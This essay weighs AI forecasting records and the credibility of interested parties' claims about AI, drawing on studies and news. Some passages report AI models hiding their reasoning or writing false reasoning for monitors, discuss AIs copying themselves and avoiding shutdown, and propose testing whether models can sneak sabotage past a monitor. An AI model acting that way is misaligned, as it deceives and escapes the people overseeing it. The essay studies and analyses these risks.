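These four outcomes were closer to a single surprise, that language models improved faster than almost anybody expected, than to four separate ones. Four separate surprises would together favor the experts by about 64 to 1, but no single row favors them by as much as four to one. The experts were less wrong, but they too thought each of the four outcomes was unlikely.

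Superforecasters and experts were both too optimistic about green technology, experts more so. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024. The median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 10,000 tons that year, while superforecasters had expected 320,000 and experts 600,000. Someone who always believed the group that expected more change would have done better on AI but worse on hydrogen.

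Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Both did much better than a sample of the educated public, but the individual forecasters didn't beat the very simple methods of assuming that nothing would change and extending the current trend. These methods suited the many questions about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that move slowly. The median of everybody's forecasts was considerably more accurate than a typical individual's, but it still didn't beat extending the trend.

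Forecasters do not always err in the same direction, so readers cannot simply correct for a consistent bias. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (Prieto, 2023) reports that forecasts in an earlier contest on the forecasting site Metaculus were too low for benchmarks and too high for computing power and numbers of research papers. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* analyzes a survey in which the errors went the other way. Forecasters expected a score of 88% on a well-known coding benchmark, but the best model got 81%, and they underestimated AI companies' revenues by half.

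The institute found no correlation between participants' short-run accuracy and their views on catastrophe. The most accurate quarter were not significantly more or less worried than the rest, so neither side can claim that the better forecasters agree with it. But accuracy on 38 questions, most of them not about AI, is weak evidence of whom to trust about AI in 2100. The next batch of questions can be scored in 2030.

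### Looking for a test that both sides would accept

For the follow-up, in the spring of 2023, the institute brought together 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 skeptics, nine of them superforecasters, to look for predictions that would change their minds. Over eight weeks, the median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median worried participant spent 31. The skeptics' median estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, while the worried group's fell from 25% to 20%. The skeptics' arguments had little to do with even that fall. Of the six worried participants who lowered their estimates, three attributed the change to policymakers and the public paying more attention to AI risk after GPT-4's release.

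Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues report in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* that the best shared test was whether METR or a similar group would conclude by 2030 that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. They expect the answer to close only about 5% of the gap between the two sides.

To get such a figure, they asked each participant how likely the finding was and how likely a catastrophe would be given that finding. They used those answers and the participant's overall estimate to calculate how likely a catastrophe would be without the finding. They could then compare any worried participant with any skeptic.

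An invented pair shows how this works. A worried forecaster puts the risk of catastrophe at 23% and a skeptic puts it at 0.12%, so they are 22.9 points apart. The worried forecaster sees a 25% chance of the finding, after which she would go up to 29%, and otherwise she would come down to 21%. The skeptic sees a 1% chance of it, after which he would go up to 2.1%, and otherwise he would come down to 0.1%. The finding would therefore leave them 26.9 points apart, and its absence 20.9. With 13%, the midpoint of their two probabilities, as the chance of the finding, the expected gap is

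(0.13 × 26.9) + (0.87 × 20.9) ≈ 21.7 points,

or about 5% less than before. For the median real pair, the expected gap fell from 22.7 points to 21.48.

In this example, the finding would widen the gap between the two in percentage points, even though the skeptic's estimate would rise about twentyfold. Rosenberg and colleagues rank their questions on a logarithmic scale because they think a move from 0.1% to 0.2% is often more significant than one from 15% to 18%.

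The 5% is an average over possible outcomes, and it was bound to be small. A consistent forecaster's probability today equals the average of the probabilities she may hold later, weighted by how likely she is to hold each. Someone who now assigns 0.12% can therefore expect at most a 12% chance of ever reaching 1%. A skeptic can be open-minded and still expect to change her mind very little, because expecting a larger change would contradict her own forecast.

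The two sides can also disagree sharply on a near-term question that has little bearing on catastrophe. The median worried participant gave a 40% chance that evidence of misalignment would appear by 2030, and the median skeptic gave 1%. Yet the skeptics' median estimate of the risk of catastrophe would be 0.25% if such evidence appeared and 0.15% if it didn't. The result would show which side better understood the next few years of AI, but the losing side would hardly change its view of the risk of catastrophe.

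The skeptics' most informative question was whether superforecasters would change their minds about AI risk. For the worried group, the most informative question with an answer by 2030 was whether respected alignment researchers would change theirs. It makes sense to watch colleagues whose judgment you trust, but someone in each group still has to learn first from evidence other than their colleagues' opinions.

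Even the best shared test had a measurement problem, because two people could give the same probability while thinking of different events. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary on the forum LessWrong asked what "avoiding shutdown" meant. An AI might only have to rent servers from several companies and start a new copy whenever somebody deleted one, or it might have to break into secure computing centers, which is far harder.

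The two groups were much closer about the distant future. Both gave a median probability of about 90% that AI will outperform people at nearly all economically valuable mental work by 2100. The skeptics put the chance that AI does humanity severe harm within the next thousand years at 30%, and the worried group put it at 40%. The worried group's median date for AI displacing people as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the skeptics' was 2450. Much of the disagreement about this century is therefore about timing, though the groups also disagreed about how hard it would be to kill everyone.

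### How *AI 2027* has scored

Daniel Kokotajlo, who now runs the AI Futures Project, published *AI 2027* with several colleagues in April 2025. In this scenario, AI takes over programming at a leading company in early 2027 and becomes superintelligent by the end of that year. The scenario includes many dated figures that people can check.

*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, February 2026) estimated that the world was moving at about 65% of the scenario's pace. At that rate, something the scenario placed 12 months after publication would take more than 18 months. The figure depends on how the predictions are averaged. The median across all 15 was 84%, but seven of them were about computing power, so Lifland and Kokotajlo preferred to average by category.

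OpenAI's revenue reached about $20 billion a year, slightly above the $18 billion the scenario predicted for its leading company. The scenario predicted that the best score on a test of fixing software bugs would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the actual best score was only 74.5%. Most of the qualitative predictions held up, but some were unlikely to fail. Lifland and Kokotajlo admit that a passage on how companies train models to follow a written set of rules was already true when they published it.

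In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) raised their estimate of the pace to between 70% and 90% in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. The increase doesn't show that progress sped up, because they had dropped some older predictions, including the benchmark scores for mid-2025. Their largest numerical miss was on how much the public would care about AI. The scenario also had China merging its AI projects by mid-2026, and they think they would have heard if it had.

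These people are grading their own work, but others have checked it. *AI 2027 Tracker* (2026), an independent project, lists the evidence for and against each prediction. The forecasting company FutureSearch (2026) had studied the models behind *AI 2027* and expected slower progress, so its assessment is stronger evidence than a self-assessment. Looking back after a year, it found many of the specific predictions "scarily close" to reality.

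Still, most of these predictions looked less than 18 months ahead, and many could have been made by extending the trends of early 2025. Kokotajlo took a bigger risk in August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT, with an essay on what 2026 would look like. Collier (2026) goes through it with him in *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*. Kokotajlo expected models that work for longer before answering, American limits on chip exports to China, hundreds of millions of people talking to chatbots, and useful AI assistants in 2026. All of this happened, though he got some of the dates wrong and underestimated the number of chatbot users. He was wrong about how soon new chip factories would open, and about a flood of AI propaganda that would split the internet into separate political camps.

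That is an impressive record for a five-year forecast. But people discuss the essay in 2026 partly because it turned out well, and nobody has scored all the similar essays from 2021.

None of these results tests the claim that made *AI 2027* famous, that automated research leads quickly to superintelligence, because that part of the scenario is still in the future. *Situational Awareness, a two-year scorecard* (2026), which grades a different forecast, likewise marks both the intelligence explosion and superintelligence as pending.

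### How the normal-technology forecasts have scored

In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor said they had tried to make predictions that would show whether AI was behaving like a normal technology. They gave no probabilities, so nobody can score their predictions as precisely as those in *AI 2027*. Another skeptic, the roboticist Rodney Brooks, has made predictions that are easier to score. He published dated predictions about robots, AI and space travel in January 2018, and Brooks (2026) is his eighth annual update on how they have held up.

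Their forecast of slow economic effects fits the evidence so far. In May 2026 the journalist Derek Thompson pointed to average growth, low unemployment, and rising employment and pay even in jobs that had seemed easy to automate. But Kokotajlo's 2021 essay also predicted that AI would add nothing to growth in 2026, so ordinary growth doesn't favor either side.

The economic forecast also doesn't test Kapoor and Narayanan's views on danger, as they acknowledge. Their economic argument relies on how slowly organizations adopt new tools, but someone who wants to attack a power grid with AI doesn't have to wait for organizations to adopt it. Their argument about misuse depends instead on whether new abilities help defenders more than attackers.

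"AI as Normal Technology" makes two other, riskier predictions: that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting political events, or at persuading others to act against their own interests. The forecasting prediction had not failed by early 2026, when superforecasters still led ForecastBench overall, according to Good Judgment. If AI beats their score by 2028, the prediction will look doubtful, although many of ForecastBench's questions concern weather, sports and finance, which suit AI better than politics does. There is much less evidence about persuasion.

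A commenter in *Is AI as Normal Technology a misnomer* recalls Narayanan saying in an interview that he would revise his view significantly if a fairly general-purpose personal assistant worked out of the box in 2025 or 2026. This was a good prediction because it had a deadline and could turn out wrong. Kokotajlo thinks 2026 is the year of the AI assistant. But nobody specified how many errors such an assistant could make and still count as working, so the two men could disagree about whether the same product qualified.

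### Similar years, different endings

In July 2025 Kapoor and Thomas Larsen, one of Kokotajlo's coauthors, attended a workshop with the computer scientist Nicholas Carlini, who later brought the rest of both camps together. They spent two days looking for near-term predictions on which the camps strongly disagreed, and were surprised to find none. *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025) then set out what both camps expect. They think AI may match or beat experts on most existing benchmarks by 2027 or 2028, yet still fail at booking a flight in 2029. They also expect that in early 2029 the world will probably look much as it did in 2025, with most people still in work and AI unable to make scientific discoveries independently.

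If mathematics counts as science, that last prediction failed in October 2026, when OpenAI's models produced new theorems, most of them from a single prompt. Both camps had made the prediction, so its failure counts against both and doesn't help decide between them.

Most news before 2030 would not show which side is right. For example, an ordinary 2028 would not vindicate Narayanan and Kapoor, nor would a record benchmark score vindicate Kokotajlo. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 survey, about 80% of each group expected 2030 to resemble 2026, which suggests that near-term news would also do little to settle disagreements well beyond these two camps.

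The forecasts aren't identical, though. Brendan Halstead, Lifland and Kokotajlo's coauthor, gives a 60% chance that an "automated coder" will exist by January 2030, meaning an AI so good that the leading company would sooner fire its human programmers than stop using AI to write code. Narayanan and Kapoor haven't published odds, but 5% would suit their view. With those odds, the arrival of such an AI by that date would favor Halstead by 60 to 5, or 12 to 1. If it doesn't arrive, the evidence would favor the skeptics by 95 to 40, or only about 2.4 to 1, which would do little to settle the argument.

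Halstead's forecast applies only if companies develop AI as fast as they technically can. That condition is sensible, since governments might slow them down, but it also lets him blame a slowdown if the date passes and the forecast has not come true. Both sides should agree now on what would count as a slowdown.

### Predictions that would still divide them

Further reports of AI misbehaving will probably not separate these two camps. Lifland and colleagues agree across the divide that current AI is misaligned in ways that tests often miss, and that it will stay so on the present course. (Such reports might still move the skeptics of 2023, who gave evidence of misalignment only a 1% chance.)

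The two camps do disagree about control. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Larsen expect methods that don't depend on alignment, such as monitoring, to fail as AI becomes superhuman, while Narayanan and Kapoor expect them to keep the risks manageable. Testers could have each new model try to sneak sabotage past a monitoring system with a fixed budget, and publish the share of attempts it catches. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Larsen should expect that share to fall as models improve. Narayanan and Kapoor should expect it not to, since defenders can use better AI too.

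They would also disagree about the pace of AI research. Kokotajlo estimates that AI now lets programmers at the leading companies work about twice as fast, and that the gain (the speed multiple minus one) doubles every five months. Starting from August 2026, programmers would then work 3 times as fast as without AI in January 2027, 5 times in June and 9 times in November. They would reach 20 times, the speed at which he expects the automated coder, in about May 2028. Narayanan and Kapoor would expect research as a whole to run into bottlenecks, such as a shortage of real-world data, long before AI could do all of it.

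These predictions give dates and numbers, so they could fail, but nobody yet agrees on the starting point. Anthropic's employees estimated in April that AI made them about four times as fast at coding, while a METR study found gains of only 4% to 20%. METR thinks its figures are too low because people who rely on AI were less willing to take part. Two honest observers could therefore disagree in 2027 about whether the speedup had reached five times. A controlled trial inside several companies, repeated every six months with the same rules, would resolve most of this disagreement.

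Short-run economic growth is a poor test of the danger from AI. Rosenberg and colleagues asked a worried group and a skeptical group whether American growth would average more than 4% from 2023 to 2030. In each group, the median member would not have changed their estimate of the risk of catastrophe whatever the result. The groups disagreed much more about whether growth would exceed 15% in any year before 2070, to which the worried group gave a median probability of 43% and the skeptics 2%. But one worried participant said that if humanity had survived such a year, he would lower his estimate of the risk, because the dangerous AI would already have arrived without killing everyone.

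## Claims made by people with something to gain

Until such predictions can be checked, most people have to rely on what insiders and experts say about AI, and many of those speakers have money or a reputation at stake. Their word should count for less the more likely they would be to say the same thing if it were false.

Suppose one in ten products of a certain kind is unprecedented, and a founder says that hers is. There is a 95% chance that she would say so if it were true, and an 80% chance if it were false, because she has shares to sell and probably believes in her product anyway. The likelihood ratio is 95 ÷ 80, or about 1.2, so her statement raises the probability from 10% to only about 12%. Her silence would be more informative, lowering the probability to less than 3%, because she would stay quiet 5% of the time if the claim were true and 20% of the time if it were false.

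Now suppose she promises to refund every customer if the product fails an outside test that all its rivals have failed. She would do this 40% of the time if the claim were true, but only 4% of the time if it were false, because the refunds could ruin her. The ratio is now ten, which raises the probability that the claim is true to about 53%. It doesn't rise further because some founders are sincerely wrong and would make the promise too.

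### Bids and drug trials

Strategic misrepresentation means deliberately and systematically distorting information to get something, such as approval for a project. *Top-Ten Behavioral Biases in Project Management* (Flyvbjerg, 2021) quotes a consultant who asked an engineer why his cost estimates were always too low. The engineer replied that if they gave the true costs, "nothing would be built." The architect Jean Nouvel said that in three out of four cases in France, the first budget is whatever sum politicians will accept and has no technical basis.

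Kahneman attributed the same overruns to honest optimism, and in 2003 an editor at *Harvard Business Review* asked whether he or Flyvbjerg was right. The two argued in the magazine, then in private, and Kahneman interviewed planning officials in New York. They came to agree that optimism affects nearly every project and that deception also plays a part when the stakes and political pressure are high. Flyvbjerg gave optimism a larger role in his later work, and Kahneman wrote that errors in a first budget "are not always innocent." These statements are more credible than further defenses of their own theories would have been, because each man was conceding a point to a rival theory.

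Nobody knows what share of low bids are lies. Flyvbjerg argues that the pattern of overruns fits his theory, but optimism would produce the same pattern, and a few confessions don't show how common lying is. A reader can discount a low bid without knowing whether it is a lie, because a liar and an optimist would both submit the low figure. The difference matters more for the remedy. An honest planner may raise her estimate when she sees the record of past overruns, whereas a dishonest one already knows the record and would like to keep it out of the discussion. A convenient way to do that is to call the project unique, as many honest planners also do.

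Medicine has better data on claims made by people with something to gain. In 2017 Andreas Lundh and colleagues published *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a review for Cochrane, an organization that pools the results of medical research. It combined 75 papers that compared industry-funded studies of drugs and devices with other studies. The industry-funded studies reported favorable results about 27% more often and reached favorable conclusions about 34% more often. They did no worse on standard quality checks, and more often kept patients and doctors from knowing who got which treatment.

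In 2006, Stephan Heres and colleagues reviewed trials comparing newer antipsychotic drugs with each other. In 90% of the trials funded by a drug company, the sponsor's drug came out ahead. Whether olanzapine or risperidone won depended on which company paid. One innocent explanation for sponsors' success is that companies pay for trials of drugs they already expect to work, but that can't explain why each of these two drugs beat the other. A sponsor can get this result without faking anything, for instance by giving the rival drug at a poor dose.

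Companies can also leave unfavorable results unpublished. Erick Turner and colleagues (2008) obtained the US Food and Drug Administration's files on 74 antidepressant trials. The FDA had judged 51% of the trials positive, but 94% of those published in journals appeared positive.

A sponsored study is still worth reading. Suppose independent studies favor 80% of good drugs and 20% of bad ones, a likelihood ratio of 4, while sponsored studies favor 90% of good drugs and 45% of bad ones, a ratio of 2. Sponsorship halves the ratio, but a favorable sponsored study would still change a reader's belief much more than the founder's boast would.

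### Whether warnings about AI are advertising

AI companies gain when people believe their products are more powerful than anything before. Many critics think warnings of disaster serve the same purpose. In June 2026, days after filing confidentially to go public, Anthropic wrote that the world might benefit from slower AI development. Bloomberg's *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (2026) notes that critics had long accused the company of "doom marketing." The computer scientist Cal Newport, in *Dear AI Companies*, calls the practice "doom trolling" and wants AI companies to behave like ordinary makers of consumer products.

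Lee Vinsel, who studies technology and society, coined the word "criti-hype" for criticism that depends on a technology's hype and adds to it. *To Be, Or Not To Be?* (2024) gives the example of a US senator who worried that governments would use emotion-reading software to pick out dissidents in a crowd with great accuracy. The senator assumed that the software works. If it doesn't, the people it harms include job applicants it wrongly marks down, and a law written to prevent highly accurate government surveillance may not protect them.

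Investors seem to take warnings about AI's dangers calmly. In Axios' *AI doomerism isn't on investors' list of worries* (2026), an analyst at Bloomberg Intelligence says that if AI is that dangerous, companies and governments will have to buy more of it to defend themselves. Paul Kedrosky, an investor, reports that some of his peers fear talk of doom will prompt the White House to take a stake in the companies. So a warning might help a company or hurt it. Because it might help, a company could plausibly issue one without believing it, which makes the warning by itself weak evidence of danger.

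The warnings may still be sincere. In 1960, when there were no AI shares to sell, the mathematician Norbert Wiener warned that people might be unable to stop a machine whose purposes differed from theirs. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) also questions whether talk of extinction created the investment boom. A simpler explanation is that ChatGPT attracted the money, and the rush to build made more people worry.

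A company's sacrifices are better evidence of what it believes than its statements are. Anthropic's proposed slowdown applied only if its peers agreed and somebody could enforce the deal, so Anthropic would give up nothing if they refused. In August 2026 OpenAI paused parts of its work on its Astra model. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) describes this as perhaps the first time a leading company had publicly slowed a model over cybersecurity concerns. A pause loses time against competitors, but this sacrifice was limited because OpenAI said from the start that it would eventually release the model.

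### Donors, investors and authors

Organizations that study AI risk usually depend on donors who share their concern, so a researcher there who decided that the risk was negligible would undermine the case for her own job. Open Philanthropy, which gives money to reduce AI risk, paid for the 2023 project that brought worried and skeptical forecasters together, and its staff helped to find the worried ones, as the organizers disclosed. This selection did little harm to their study of why the two sides disagree, since they wanted people who disagreed. But it means that neither the worried group's 20% estimate nor the skeptics' 0.12% is a guide to what experts in general believe.

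The sources of this money may change. AI & Tech Brief reported in July 2026 that newly rich employees of OpenAI and Anthropic were looking for causes to support. If they choose AI safety, money from the companies' shares will fund some of the companies' critics.

Skeptics can have money at stake too. In 2024 Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm with large investments in AI, campaigned against a California bill that would have made developers of the largest models write and follow safety plans. Such a firm gains if lawmakers think the dangers are speculative. Tawil, of the Carnegie Endowment, charted views about AI and jobs, placing the firm's cofounder Marc Andreessen among "the excited" and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, among "the alarmed." Both have fortunes tied up in AI. Much like Adler's theory of inferiority, a theory that explains Andreessen's optimism and Amodei's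 alarm by their investments would fit whatever they said.

A reputation can bias people as much as money can. Narayanan and Kapoor named their newsletter after their thesis, and Kokotajlo is best known for a scenario with a year in its title. Changing their minds would embarrass all three, though all three have publicly revised parts of their views. Hardly anyone discloses this kind of interest. One exception is the managing editor of the journal that published Jones's essay on AI and growth. He summarized the essay on his blog, Conversable Economist, and disclosed "an intellectual conflict of interest" because he finds what his journal publishes interesting.

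Storm, in a working paper for the Institute for New Economic Thinking, advises readers to think of Bertrand Russell's teapot whenever a leader of the AI industry speaks. Russell imagined a teapot orbiting the sun, too small for any telescope to find. Nobody could prove it wasn't there, but that would be no reason to believe in it. The advice works for vague promises of superintelligence but not for a revenue figure or a mathematical proof, which people can check. Storm also writes that the AI bubble is about to pop, but readers can't check that prediction without a date.

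### An economist who joined Anthropic

Jones's essay has become one of the main sources for the view that AI's large economic gains will take decades. According to the note at the head of Huxiu's Chinese translation, Anthropic approached him about a job when the essay was already in proof. On June 30, 2026, he went on leave from Stanford to become a paid employee of the company.

The timing removes the most obvious worry, that Jones wrote the essay for his employer. He may still have hoped that an AI company would notice it, but it is hard to say which way that hope would have pushed him. A company about to sell shares would welcome his claim that AI is probably the most transformative technology of the modern era, but not his prediction of a wait of decades. Readers can also compare the essay with his working-paper version, which makes the same argument about weak links. The argument consists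 of a formula and public statistics, so someone who distrusts him can put in different numbers and check the result.

Charles Jones's future statements will be harder to weigh. SIEPR's *Stanford economist Charles Jones named to Federal Reserve task force* reports that he now helps lead a group advising the Federal Reserve on productivity and jobs. The other two leaders are Andreessen and an executive at Microsoft, which has invested heavily in OpenAI. UVA Darden (2025) reported that Anton Korinek, an economist who takes rapid automation seriously, joined a council that advises Anthropic on its economic research. Ignoring everyone with such ties would exclude many of the people who know most about the subject.

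Disclosing a conflict of interest doesn't solve the problem of biased advice. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005), Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore had people guess the value of a jar of coins with help from advisers who had seen it up close. Some advisers earned more if the guesses were too high. When they had to disclose this, they exaggerated more, and the guessers didn't discount the advice enough to make up for it.

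### Employees who have seen the unreleased models

Axios' *The AI twilight zone* (2026) points out that companies work with their models for weeks before the public sees them, and see early results from future models months ahead. The people with the best information about AI therefore often have the largest stake in it. An insider quoted by Fortune (2026) said that employees are more concerned the more senior they are. Senior employees know more, but they also tend to own more shares.

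On November 24, 2026, five days after Anthropic's public offering, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reported that many employees of the two companies no longer believe their strongest models can be released safely. More than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates told Mills that the models are hard or impossible to control in internal tests, and that the most advanced ones sometimes hide their reasoning or write a false version of it for the humans monitoring them. Some thought the problem could be fixed, and others wanted the companies to stop training new models.

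Whether two dozen sources is a lot depends on how many people a reporter could have found. If two companies had 8,000 employees between them and only 1% were this alarmed, there would still be 80 such people to call. The sources are also anonymous, so outsiders can't ask what they own or what they saw. Their claims could work for or against their own interests, because a model too dangerous to release earns less money but also sounds extremely powerful. Mills describes one idea in which companies keep their best models to themselves and sell products made with them. That might protect the public, but it would also leave the companies as the only ones with full use of the most capable AI.

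Part of the report has support independent of its sources. They said the unreleased models are far more powerful than the public ones, and an unreleased version of Claude had just helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis. Their claims about control have no comparable support, although the break-ins during security tests show that containment has failed before. Neither company contradicted the sources in its reply. OpenAI said that new safety requirements could slow its releases, and Anthropic said that "the hardest safety work is still ahead." A company that had just sold shares would have had some reason to deny the story if it could, so the lack of a denial makes the story slightly more credible.

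Jacob Coxon gave up his Anthropic equity when he resigned in September 2026 and accused Anthropic and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives." He had spent three years doing research at the two companies. His posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to *‘Gambling with our lives’* (Huamani, 2026). *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* (Axios, 2026) reports that he had been at Anthropic for four months and that his shares there would have become his after six. He still owns shares in OpenAI.

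Coxon gave up his Anthropic shares, which is good evidence that he means what he says. It is much weaker evidence that he is right, because a sincere person can misjudge a danger, and colleagues who looked at the same models and felt reassured had no reason to resign and say so publicly. His most credible statement may be one that got less attention. He told Axios he was worried that Anthropic would have to compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but that he had not seen it do so. He had no motive to invent that admission, since it weakens his case.

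### Why an interest doesn't refute an argument

A roofer who says your roof leaks stands to gain if you believe him. That is a good reason not to take his word for it, but his motive doesn't affect whether the roof leaks, and you can check the attic with a flashlight. Logicians call it a fallacy to reject an argument because of who is making it. The fallacy is tempting because the roofer's motive does justify discounting his testimony.

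Most real arguments contain some testimony. If a company argues that its model is safe because it passed the company's tests, a reader can judge whether passing those tests would imply safety, but has to trust the company about the results. An interested party also chooses which arguments to present, so ten good arguments from a salesman are weaker evidence than ten from someone who was also looking for arguments against the claim.

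Few announcements have come with a stronger motive than the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which an Anthropic mathematician released within days of the company's public offering. The motive turned out not to matter, because anyone could run the proof through a checker. Several other kinds of claim about AI can be tested without relying on the speaker's honesty:

- **Abilities of released models.** Outsiders can repeat a company's test on the version that customers use, with new questions that the developer hasn't seen.
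- **Dated predictions.** The New Republic's *The AI Giants’ Doomsaying Is Also a Sales Pitch* quotes Jack Clark of Anthropic as saying that by the end of 2028 an AI will more likely than not be able to build a better version of itself unaided. His shares will have no bearing on whether one can.
- **Calculations.** A reader can redo a growth model or a risk estimate with other assumptions, and see which of them the conclusion depends on.
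- **Earlier statements.** If someone said the same thing before acquiring the interest, the interest didn't cause it.
- **Omissions.** Where researchers have registered their studies in advance, anyone can count how many never appeared.

Company accounts require some trust in the auditors, but executives can go to prison for falsifying them.

This list leaves out the behavior of unreleased models, which most worried the employees in November. Companies could let outside testers examine these models and publish whatever they find, so that readers would have to trust the testers but not the company. METR's October assessment of Anthropic was a step in that direction, but Anthropic decided which evidence the public could see.
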